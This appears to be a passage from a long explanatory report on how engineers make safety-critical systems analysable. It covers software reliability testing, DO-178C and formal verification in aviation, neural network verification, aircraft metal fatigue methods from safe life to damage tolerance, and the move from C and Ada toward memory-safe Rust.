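At one run per second, that gives about one failure in 100 million hours, from programs that a laboratory could test in a few weeks. But Butler and Finelli show that if the failures are not independent, the rate could be anything from zero to about one failure in 100 hours.

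John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

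The individual programs were very reliable: six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. About half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one program.

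Some of these shared mistakes occurred in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is zero or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

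Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that his group had never tested for independence, and that a NASA-led team using a more disciplined process had confirmed their result. They had not claimed that voting was useless. In their own data, groups of three versions failed on about 0.00004 of inputs, compared with an average of 0.0007 for single versions. From the single versions' failure rates, we can calculate that the groups would have failed on only about 0.000001 of inputs if errors had been independent. Nobody could have predicted the actual improvement from tests of the individual versions.

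The same result appeared when AI wrote the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed on 429 inputs out of a million, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Having the programs vote in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed. Butler and Finelli's warning still applies, because a million inputs can reveal shared errors only when they are fairly common. If a pair of programs fails together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

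### What the standards require

Neither testing nor voting could demonstrate the required failure rate, so regulators settled for evidence about how a manufacturer had developed and checked its software. The main standard was DO-178B, published in 1992, until DO-178C replaced it in 2011. DO-178C assigns each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The manufacturer must meet more objectives at higher levels, up to 71 at Level A, the highest.

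| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition must be shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | The standard imposes no objectives |

Engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, and trace each piece of code to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, the code may have no stated purpose, or a requirement may be missing.

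To illustrate the Level A rule, suppose an alarm sounds if the landing gear is up *and* either the aircraft is low *or* the flaps are set for landing. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show each condition changing the outcome while the other two stay fixed. This makes testing manageable, but coverage is still far from proof because the tests try only a few of the values the same code might process.

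This procedure does not yield a failure rate. DO-178C does not endorse methods of predicting one from how a program was developed, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In a harsh paraphrase of the earlier version, Littlewood and Strigini had said that it demanded a very low failure probability and then accepted an insufficient method because nobody could demonstrate that probability. Some engineers instead concluded from the same facts that certification without a number must be right. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini replied that the only way to settle the disagreement was to ask which practices lead to fewer accidents, and that the industry had collected very little evidence on this.

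DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C, allows but does not require manufacturers to use formal verification to meet some objectives that would otherwise call for tests. The method must be *sound*, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. If proofs replace tests of individual functions, coverage measurements no longer apply, so the engineers must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. They must still run some tests on the real computer, since the proof may rest on false assumptions about the hardware.

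### Proof at Airbus

Airbus began introducing formal tools in about 2001, before DO-333. For parts of the A380's software, its engineers used a French tool called Caveat to replace *unit tests*, which check one function at a time, with *unit proofs*. An engineer writes down what must be true before and after the function runs. The tool works backwards through the code, finds the condition that would guarantee the desired result, and tries to prove that the starting assumptions imply that condition.

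For example, a function might limit a command to between −30 and 30 degrees. Its specification might state that the result always lies in that range and equals the command whenever the command is already in range. A tester would try a handful of values, such as −31, −30, 0, 30 and 31. A proof considers three cases (too low, in range and too high) and covers every possible input, which means about four billion values for a 32-bit input. Airbus had a commercial reason to use proof, because unit testing at Level A is slow and expensive.

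Caveat checks whether a function does its particular job. Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris, checks a whole program for *run-time errors* such as dividing by zero, overflowing a number or reading past the end of a table. It tracks the range of values that each variable could take, without running the program. If *x* lies between 0 and 10, then *x* + 1 lies between 1 and 11, so dividing by it is safe. The ranges must include every possible value, but they may also include impossible ones. If we use only the range of *x*, we can conclude only that *x* − *x* lies between −10 and 10, although it is always zero. Using ranges alone would cause many false alarms, so Astrée's designers added ways to record relations between variables, and special treatment for the filters that flight software uses to smooth measurements.

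In November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight control program of the A340, which has 132,000 lines of C. In 80 minutes on an ordinary computer, it proved that no run-time error was possible and raised no false alarms. Airbus helped by generating most of this code automatically from diagrams and keeping its structure simple. Johnson and Butler had argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only when engineers design a system with it in mind.

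Both tools examine the C code, but the aircraft runs machine code, and a compiler can introduce errors in translation. Airbus had therefore traditionally switched off its compiler's optimisations, so that engineers could match the machine code to the source by inspection. CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria, removes much of this risk. A machine-checked proof shows that if the C program has a well-defined meaning, the machine code behaves in a way that this meaning allows. In 2009 the compiler and its proof came to about 42,000 lines. The proof covers CompCert's optimisations, and when engineers tried the compiler on Airbus flight control code, the worst-case running time fell by about 12 per cent on average compared with the unoptimised compiler.

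CompCert has also had an unusually demanding independent test. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah used millions of random programs to test compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. They found a few in parts of CompCert that its proof did not cover, but in six years of computing time they found no wrong translation in the part it covered. Littlewood and Strigini complained the same year that nobody recorded how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. The Utah test provides that kind of evidence for one program, but we still lack similar figures for the field.

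### HACMS

In 2012 the American military research agency DARPA began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to test whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Its aircraft were a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, a team of professional attackers could take control of the quadcopter. The researchers then rebuilt its software, writing much of it in languages that rule out common memory errors. After 18 months the attackers spent six weeks trying to break into the new version, with full access to the source code, and failed.

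The researchers ran the helicopter's software on seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 9,000 lines with a proof of about 200,000 lines. The proof shows, among other things, that a program running in one compartment can't interfere with another except through channels the system's designers allow. The researchers gave the attackers control of the compartment that ran the camera. The attackers could crash the camera's software but could not reach the flight controls, even when they tried during flight.

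The six weeks of failed attacks were only a test, with the limits described above. More importantly, the researchers did not have to verify everything. They proved a small part of the software correct and used it to contain the rest, so most of HACMS's protection came from a safeguard whose behaviour could be analyzed. This takes much less work than replacing a whole system, but it helps only where the dangerous functions can be separated from the others, and flight control software can't be isolated from the flight controls.

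### When the specification is wrong

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS, a function Boeing had added to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, then pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and stop it.

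The software did what its requirements specified, so neither a perfect proof that the code met those requirements nor thousands more tests against them would have changed anything. In a similar but less deadly case in 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Its computers had a rule for ignoring brief spikes in sensor data, but the rule failed if a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first. Investigators knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The failure didn't involve division by zero or overflow, so an analysis like Astrée's would not have caught the flaw.

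Littlewood and Strigini consider such mismatches between a formal description and reality a more fundamental problem than errors in proofs. Defenders of formal methods reply that writing the description forces engineers to state their assumptions where others can question them. If someone at Boeing had tried to prove that no single sensor failure could push the nose down repeatedly, the attempt would have failed and exposed the flaw. The defenders seem right, but somebody still has to think of the property to prove. For MCAS, that property concerned a standard question in aviation safety, which Boeing answered badly. Thinking of the right property for the A330's spikes would have taken more imagination, though a prover used to check whether any pattern of false readings could cause a dive would have searched cases that no tester had considered.

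### Downer's explanation of safe airliners

In his book *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, accepts that nobody can establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate from tests and analysis. Yet airliners have become extraordinarily reliable. He argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly them for tens of millions of hours, so engineers can learn from rare failures and correct them. In his view, the formal assessments that regulators collect get credit for reliability that comes from this experience.

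A design that replaces a dominant technology may be easier to analyse, but it starts without the old design's service record. If Downer is right, its first years may be its most dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point in 1993, when they listed small changes to trusted designs among the best sources of confidence in conventional engineering.

Fly-by-wire is some evidence against Downer. It was a large change, and although several A320s crashed in the early years, the official investigations did not blame a malfunction of the flight control software. But Airbus did not make the change all at once, so Downer could fairly count it as the cautious evolution he describes. Knight and Leveson mention that the earlier A310 already used two differently written programs to control its slats and flaps. If the programs disagreed, the system disconnected and the crew could land without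 it. The A320 also kept a mechanical connection to its rudder and tail trim.

His argument is weaker for software than for engines or wings. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no good measure of how similar two programs are, and ask whether experience with an automatic landing system should count as evidence about a fly-by-wire system at all. A one-line change can make years of service history irrelevant. Engineers can run a proof again after every change, so formal verification is most useful where accumulated experience is least reliable. Service experience is still the better guide to whether the specification was right, but it revealed the A330's flaw only after passengers had been thrown against the cabin ceiling.

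### Neural networks in aircraft

The rules for conventional software fit neural networks badly. Under DO-178C an engineer should be able to trace code to a requirement, but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37. Test coverage is also almost meaningless, because a network runs largely the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test may run nearly every line.

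The best-known attempt at proof concerns ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for each kind of encounter and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks, which take up a few megabytes in total, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

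In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University set out to prove properties of these networks. One was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 internal units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we specify which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve. But there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of cases. The researchers' program, Reluplex, leaves the cases open at first and splits a unit into its two cases only when it must. It proved most of the properties they tried, and for one network it found a property-violating input that random testing could easily have missed.

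Later programs are much faster, but ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case. Its networks are tiny, with about 13,000 weights each, and their designers already had a table of right answers from which to write a specification. A network that recognises runways in camera images is larger, and its designers can't write such a specification because nobody can define precisely which sets of pixels show a runway.

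The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. It published its first proposal in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. It plans a second proposal that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA widened its technical guidance to include *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error, and more advanced automation where the human user may be remote or absent.

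The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap of principles, not binding requirements. It favours gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning. Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, intended to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary code. The committee has concentrated on models that stop learning before they enter service, which at least gives assessors something fixed to examine.

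Developers are mostly proposing systems that advise. In September 2026 EASA invited votes on ten AI projects chosen from 50 entries. One of them, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare their options during a flight and is meant to show them its reasoning. The company says, in a description quoted by Ryan, that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

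## Metal fatigue in aircraft, from safe life to damage tolerance

Regulators had to decide how far testing could establish the safety of metal structures decades before they faced a similar question about flight software. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, accidents discredited two methods of preventing aircraft from breaking up in the air. The method that followed, damage tolerance, requires engineers to assume that a structure already contains a crack and to calculate how fast it will grow. Manufacturers kept building in aluminium and steel but changed how they designed, tested and inspected aircraft. Here, more clearly than in flight control or software, an industry replaced its usual method with one that was easier to analyze in order to improve safety, although crashes prompted most of the change.

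### Fatigue and safe life

*Fatigue* is the growth of cracks in metal under repeated loads, each too small to break the metal alone. A paper clip snaps after several bends because of fatigue. Engineers first identified it in train axles in the early 1800s. According to Jack Roper, a fatigue crack in a propeller shaft delayed the Wright brothers' first powered flight. An airliner's cabin stretches slightly each time the crew pressurises it, usually once a flight, and gusts and manoeuvres bend the wings far more often.

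The *safe-life* method guards against fatigue by retiring every part of a given type at a fixed age. To set that age, engineers load a specimen repeatedly, in a pattern meant to represent service, until it breaks, then divide its life by a safety factor. They need the factor because seemingly identical parts last for different times. Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, says the US Air Force usually divided by four, so a fighter meant to fly for 4,000 hours had to survive 16,000 in the laboratory. By Lincoln's figures, a factor of about 3.5 may be enough for aluminium, but high-strength steel varies more and may need 13.

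This calculation assumes that the parts in service resemble the one tested in the laboratory. A part with a *rogue flaw*, such as a badly drilled hole or a crack from forging, may have lost most of its fatigue life before its first flight. A test of one or two specimens will almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one part in several hundred.

### The Comets, 1954

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold about 50 per cent more pressure. De Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice their working pressure. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that the company and its regulator both believed a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue. In 1953, with Comets already in service,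 de Havilland checked this by pressurising one of the sections repeatedly. It lasted 18,000 cycles, well beyond the 10,000 flights the company wanted.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. De Havilland modified the fleet to address every suspected cause, which did not include cabin fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people. Investigators then put a third Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out of its cabin. The cabin split at the corner of an escape hatch after about 3,060 pressurisation cycles, counting its earlier flights.

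The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why the company's own test had lasted much longer. An earlier test to double pressure had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which made it more resistant to fatigue. Comets in service had not been through that earlier test. De Havilland had also calculated only an average stress near the corners, 28,000 pounds per square inch, and relied on tests for the rest. The court's technical advisers concluded that the stress at the edge of the window was probably above 40,000, in a metal that breaks at about 65,000. The court found that the company had followed good practice for its time.

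The accidents showed that a large margin of strength does not protect against fatigue, but they are weaker evidence against safe life itself. If de Havilland had tested a fresh cabin, found a life of 3,060 flights and divided by four, it would have retired each aircraft after 765 flights, before either of the two broke up. But nobody could have run an airline on those terms. According to *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016), the civil industry moved on from safe life partly because safe lives short enough to trust were too short to be economic.

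In the late 1950s airliner manufacturers adopted *fail-safe* design, in which the structure can still carry its loads after one member breaks. Inspectors should then find the broken member before a second one fails. The Air Force had not yet adopted even safe life. It had accepted its B-47 bomber after strength tests alone, and in March and April 1958 four B-47s broke up from fatigue, two of them on the same day. The Air Force then began to require fatigue tests and safe lives. Three laboratories tested the B-47 under loads that were meant to be identical, but their results differed significantly.

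### The F-111, 1969

The F-111 was a fighter-bomber with wings that swept back in flight, and much of the load passed through steel fittings at the pivots. Its structure went through the full safe-life procedure. After several failures and repairs, a test article survived 16,000 simulated hours. The test loads were harsher than those the Air Force expected in service, so it credited the aircraft with a life of 6,000 hours.

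On 22 December 1969 an F-111 with 107 flight hours lost its left wing over Nevada while pulling about 3.5 g, less than half its design limit. A steel part in the wing had cracked as it cooled after forging, leaving a flaw 23.4 mm long and 5.9 mm deep. The manufacturer had inspected the part with ultrasound, magnetic particles and X-rays, but the ultrasound could not detect a flaw at that angle, and the part's size and shape made the magnetic test less effective.

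A larger safety factor would not have saved the aircraft, because even the factor of 13 that Lincoln mentions for steel would have allowed it to fly for more than 1,200 hours. The crash showed that it was wrong to assume parts in service start out as sound as the part that was tested.

### The Boeing 707 at Lusaka, 1977

Fail-safe design lasted longer in civil aviation. On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter was approaching Lusaka in Zambia when the right half of its horizontal tail came off. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all six people aboard. In *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979), Britain's Accidents Investigation Branch found that a fatigue crack had been growing in the tail's rear spar for about 7,200 flights.

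Boeing had designed this spar to be fail-safe, and the FAA's *Boeing 707-300* describes how that protection was lost. Tests had shown that the smaller tail of earlier 707s could survive a broken spar member. For the larger tail of the 707-300, Boeing added a third member and calculated that the other two would hold if the upper attachment failed. After flight tests showed that the tail was too flexible, it also replaced part of the aluminium skin with stainless steel. The stiff steel put extra load on the fasteners in the spar, and a crack started at one of them, 14 inches from the attachment Boeing had analysed. Nobody had tested the new tail for fatigue, because neither American nor British rules required this for a structure declared fail-safe.

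Inspection could not make up for this. The recommended check of the tail took less than half an hour, which suggests that mechanics only looked at it, and a partial crack was too small to see that way. The damage was visible once the upper member had broken completely, but the rest of the spar could not hold until the next inspection. Inspectors later found cracks in the same spar member on 38 of the 521 aircraft in service. Fail-safe design depends on somebody finding the first failure before the remaining structure breaks, and Boeing had not calculated how long that would take.

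### Stress intensity and Paris's law

That calculation requires a way to predict crack growth. Elastic theory gives an infinite stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack, so engineers can't simply compare the highest stress with the strength of the metal. In the 1950s George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed that the stresses around the tip always form the same pattern and differ only in intensity. He measured this with the *stress intensity factor*,

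*K* = *Yσ*√(π*a*),

where *σ* is the stress in the surrounding metal, *a* is the size of the crack (half its length, if it lies in the middle of a wide sheet) and *Y* is a geometry factor that depends on the shapes of the crack and the part. A part breaks when *K* reaches a limit called the material's *fracture toughness*.

Paul Paris took a summer job at Boeing in 1955, when he knew nothing about fracture. As Paris, in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, recalls, the company wanted to be sure that its 707 would not fail as the Comets had. In 1957 he saw Irwin's equations and proposed that the rise and fall of *K* during each load cycle determines how far a crack advances. Engineers now write this as

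d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)<sup>*m*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of cycles, Δ*K* is the difference between the highest and lowest *K* in a cycle, and *C* and *m* are constants measured for each material. Suo (2014), in *Fatigue*, explains why this is so useful. Two cracks in the same material that experience the same history of *K* undergo the same process at their tips, so engineers can measure growth in a small sample and apply the result to a wing.

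By 1959 Paris had data from three independent sources, covering two aluminium alloys and growth rates that differed by a factor of 100,000. Three leading journals rejected his paper. According to UW Engineering's *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (2021), it appeared in January 1961 in *The Trend in Engineering*, a University of Washington publication. One reason for doubt was that *K* comes from elastic theory, while a growing crack permanently deforms the metal at its tip. Paris answered that the deformed zone is small and that the elastic stresses around it control what happens inside it.

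Boeing's senior engineers supported the work from the start, but others resisted it for years. Paris recalls in *Service load fatigue damage* (Paris, Tada and Donald, 1999) that in the late 1960s an outside panel reviewing research for an American supersonic airliner rejected the method because "it simply won't work". A federal agency that had repeatedly said it had no interest became the method's largest funder after 1970. Paris blames prejudice and self-interest for the resistance, but this report gives only his account of these episodes, and he was hardly neutral.

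The law is a curve fitted to measurements, and nobody derived *C* and *m* from the physics of metals. It still makes a structure analyzable in the sense used here, because engineers can calculate, within stated limits, how a crack will grow in a part they have not tested.

### A worked inspection interval

Under *damage tolerance*, engineers assume that a crack of a certain size is already present, calculate how long it will take to become critical, and schedule inspections to find it before then.

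Suppose that *C* is 10<sup>−10</sup> and *m* is 3, with crack growth in metres per cycle and *K* in MPa√m. The stress in a panel rises by 100 megapascals and falls again on each flight, the geometry factor is 1, and the panel breaks when the crack reaches 50 millimetres. With *a* in metres,

d*a*/d*N* = 10<sup>−10</sup> × (100√(π*a*))³ ≈ 0.000557 *a*<sup>1.5</sup>.

Integrating from a starting size *a*₀ to a final size *a*₁ gives the number of flights:

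*N* ≈ 3,592 × (1/√*a*₀ − 1/√*a*₁).

A crack in the panel takes about 97,500 flights to grow from 1 millimetre to 50. It grows by less than a fifty-thousandth of a millimetre per flight at first, and more than 300 times faster at the end. If inspectors can reliably detect a crack only once it reaches 5 millimetres, they have 34,700 flights left to find it. To give them two chances, the airline must inspect the panel about every 17,000 flights.

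Inspectors need two chances to find a crack because they sometimes miss one. The Air Force bases its calculations on a crack size that inspectors detect at least 90 per cent of the time. If misses were independent, inspectors would miss at most one such crack in a hundred after two inspections. But they may miss a crack hidden behind a bracket both times, much as separately written programs can fail on the same input.

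The critical size has little effect on how long a crack takes to reach it. If the panel could survive a crack of 100 millimetres, the crack would take only about 5 per cent longer to grow to that size from 1 millimetre. Stress matters much more, because with *m* at 3 the growth rate is proportional to the cube of the stress. If the stress is 20 per cent higher than the engineers think, the 34,700 flights fall to about 20,100, and an inspection every 17,000 may give only one chance to find the crack. The designers of the Lusaka aircraft had also underestimated the stress, so damage tolerance would not have protected it without accurate measurements of its loads.

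### The rules of 1974 and 1978

The F-111 fleet was the first major application of these ideas. In a programme that began in 1970, the Air Force cooled each aircraft to −40°C and loaded its wings to their design limit. Cold steel is less tough, so a smaller crack will break it. By the formula for *K*, if cooling cuts the toughness by 30 per cent, the critical crack is about half as large. An aircraft that survived therefore had no crack above a known size, and engineers could calculate how many hours a crack of that size would take to become dangerous in warmer air. The Air Force tested 340 aircraft by February 1972 and repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours. Eleven had major failures on the ground. Lincoln says each of them would have failed in flight sooner than the fatigue tests had implied, so the flaw of 1969 was not an isolated case.

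In 1974 the Air Force standard MIL-A-83444 required new aircraft to be damage tolerant. It specified the flaws designers had to assume, such as a 1.27-millimetre crack at the corner of a fastener hole in a structure that relied on slow crack growth. A structure with the assumed flaw had to last two inspection periods without failing if mechanics could inspect it, or two design lifetimes if they could not.

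The Air Force also analysed all the major aircraft it already had, which took more than a million hours of work. It kept these aircraft and learned how they would behave, which was much cheaper than buying a new fleet. Lincoln reports that maintenance centres welcomed the results because they now knew how, when and where to inspect.

The theory had been available since Paris published his law, thirteen years before the standard. Before the F-111 crash, the Air Force was considering both fracture mechanics and better statistics for safe life, and the crash led it to choose fracture mechanics. Even so, Lincoln thinks the Air Force would probably have dismissed the crash as a one-off if other aircraft had not also been in trouble. He concludes more generally that it takes a catastrophe or an economic disaster to make the Air Force act.

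Civil regulators followed with Amendment 45 to the American design rules, issued on 1 December 1978. It required makers of new airliners to evaluate damage tolerance and use the results to set inspections. The FAA says many people consider the Lusaka crash the final catalyst, but the industry was already discussing an alternative to fail-safe design before then, and Paris gives more credit to the method's success on the F-111. Both explanations can be true, since the Air Force had shown that the calculation worked in practice and the crash made the old rule harder to defend. The Air Force and the FAA could also compel the change they wanted, the Air Force as a customer and the FAA through certification.

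### Aloha Airlines 243 and widespread fatigue

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof at cruising altitude. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It had been designed before the 1978 rule and had made 89,680 flights, many of them short hops between islands in warm, salty air.

The accident began at a joint where glue and rivets held overlapping sheets of skin together. The glue was defective and moisture got in, so the bond failed and the rivets had to carry the load. Small cracks grew from many rivet holes in the same row and then suddenly joined. Straps that should have stopped a long tear had also come unglued. Boeing had warned airlines about these joints since 1972, and Wanhill and colleagues say that proper maintenance could have found the damage, so the accident was partly a failure to carry out inspections.

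It also exposed a gap in the usual calculation, which models a single crack growing through undamaged metal. In the worked example, a crack takes about 6,700 flights to grow from 25 to 50 millimetres. If a second 25-millimetre crack lies directly ahead, the two form a 50-millimetre crack as soon as they meet, which takes less than half as many flights. Engineers call the presence of many such cracks *widespread fatigue damage*.

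Specialists already knew of the danger. Tom Swift had discussed it in a lecture less than a year earlier, and the Air Force had found it in the wings of its KC-135 tankers in the 1970s. Engineers took apart six wings and found cracks close enough together for one to set off another. An analyst used these cracks to predict between one and fourteen crashes by the time the fleet reached 13,000 flight hours. The Air Force decided to replace the lower wing skins at about 8,500 hours and completed the work without losing an aircraft. This case is an exception to Lincoln's verdict. It is also close to what Constant meant by a presumptive anomaly, although the trouble was already visible in service, where a crack had suddenly run through a wing skin in about thirty cases, once for more than a metre.

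In 2011 the FAA introduced a *limit of validity* for airliners weighing more than 75,000 pounds. The limit is a stated age up to which the inspection programme is valid, and manufacturers must use full-scale fatigue tests to establish when widespread damage begins. Wanhill and colleagues point out that this limit is in effect a safe life for the whole aircraft.

### Where safe life survives

Manufacturers also still use safe life for individual parts, especially landing gear. The formula for *K* suggests why. The panel in the worked example breaks at a stress intensity of about 40 MPa√m. A steel leg might be 1.5 times as tough but carry ten times the stress, and a crack of only 1.1 millimetres would then break it. Inspectors can't count on finding a crack that small, and an aircraft has no spare leg to take the load. Manufacturers therefore test the part, divide its tested life by a safety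 factor and replace it on schedule. Civil regulators require the same approach for any structure that mechanics can't inspect, and do not accept the Air Force's option of calculating slow crack growth over two lifetimes.

Most light aircraft, some helicopter parts and the US Navy's aircraft also rely on safe life. A defect can still make a part fail before its official life ends. In 1990 an Australian Macchi trainer lost a wing at about 70 per cent of its official life because of a badly drilled hole. The air force tried to switch to inspection, but inspectors could not reliably find cracks in a wing that was not designed to be inspected. It eventually halved the permitted life and bought thirty new sets of wings.

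Carbon-fibre composites, which make up about half the structural weight of the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350, have brought back some of the old uncertainty. They resist fatigue well when undamaged, but a blow can start damage whose growth is hard to predict. According to Wanhill and colleagues, designers therefore make the parts stronger than they would otherwise need to be, so that damage should not grow at all. Manufacturers accepted composites because they wanted lighter aircraft, even though they can't yet calculate how damage grows in them as accurately as they can for a crack in aluminium.

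## Programming languages, from C and C++ to memory-safe code

Aircraft makers dealt with fatigue largely by learning to analyse the metal they already used. Programmers spent decades trying to do the same with C and its descendant C++, the languages of most operating systems and web browsers. In both languages, a small mistake can corrupt a program's memory, and testing and inspection have not caught all such mistakes. Since about 2021, several large companies have instead written much of their new code in Rust, a language whose rules prevent most of these errors. They gave security as a main reason, and no regulator forced them to switch. The US Defense Department had earlier tried and failed to force a change of language.

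### The Ada mandate

In the 1970s the US Department of Defense's contractors were using more than 450 programming languages and dialects. The department held a competition to design a common language, which it named Ada. A team led by Jean Ichbiah won. In 1983 the department required Ada for new mission-critical software, and in 1990 Congress wrote a version of the requirement into law. The department mainly wanted software that was cheaper to maintain, but it also wanted reliability. An Ada compiler is stricter than a C compiler about mixing different kinds of data, and an Ada program normally stops with an error if it tries to read or write past the end of an array.

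Early Ada compilers were slow and expensive. By the time they improved, universities were teaching C and C++, and toolmakers were selling to the much larger commercial market. The Defense Department had been a dominant buyer of software in the 1970s, but by the 1990s it made up a small share of sales. It also wanted to buy ready-made products, whose makers had no reason to use Ada. Contractors could also apply for waivers from the requirement to use Ada. In *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council committee advised the department to keep the requirement only for warfighting software and to spend money on tools. In April 1997 the department dropped the requirement and told managers to choose languages on engineering grounds.

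Arthur's model of lock-in fits this history well. The mandate added users of Ada inside defence, while a bigger market outside kept adding users of C. The mandate had some success. A 1995 survey found that the department was down to 37 general-purpose languages, and engineers still write some avionics and railway signalling software in Ada. But the department could not make the safer language dominant, even though it was a very large customer with a law behind it.

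### How a buffer overflow works

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered bytes. Suppose a C program stores each user in nine of them:

```
struct user {
    char name[8];
    char admin;
};
```

The first eight bytes hold the name, and the ninth, `admin`, is 0 unless the user is an administrator. C's standard copying function, `strcpy`, copies letters until it reaches the end of the name, without checking whether they fit. If a stranger enters a nine-letter name, the ninth letter overwrites the `admin` byte. That byte is no longer 0, so the program treats the stranger as an administrator.

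This is a *buffer overflow*. Another common error is *use-after-free*, in which a program gives up a piece of memory but later uses the old address, where something else may now be stored. Both are *memory-safety* errors. The C standard places no limit on what a program may do after one of them, so a single error can make the whole program's behaviour impossible to predict from its source code. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) attributes up to 70 per cent of high-severity vulnerabilities, the flaws most useful to attackers, to memory errors.

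Testing can miss such errors for years. The video library FFmpeg contained an overflow that occurred when a frame had exactly 65,536 slices. According to Curtail's *Claude Mythos Is Now Hunting Your Memory-Safety Bugs*, the bug went undetected for 16 years, through more than five million automated tests, until an Anthropic model found it in April 2026.

### Ownership, borrowing and unsafe code

Languages such as Java avoid use-after-free with a *garbage collector*, a program that runs in the background and frees memory only when nothing refers to it. The collector uses time and memory, sometimes at inconvenient moments, so it suits few operating system kernels. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, needs no collector because its compiler does most of the memory checks before the program runs.

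Every value in Rust belongs to one variable, its *owner*. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value. If the programmer assigns the value to another variable, ownership usually moves, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Other code can *borrow* the value through a reference. At any time, a value can have either many references that only read it or one that can change it. No reference may outlast the value.

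The following program breaks the borrowing rule:

```
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first score, and the third adds a score to the list. If the list has no spare room, the program must copy the list to a larger space and free the old one, which leaves `first` pointing at freed memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles and may pass every test in which the list has room. The Rust compiler rejects the third line because the fourth still uses `first`.

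These rules do not prevent the overflow in the earlier example, because the length of the stranger's name is unknown until the program runs. Rust therefore adds a check at that point. If the name doesn't fit, the program *panics*, which usually means that it stops. A crash is still a fault, but it prevents the stranger from using the overflow to become an administrator.

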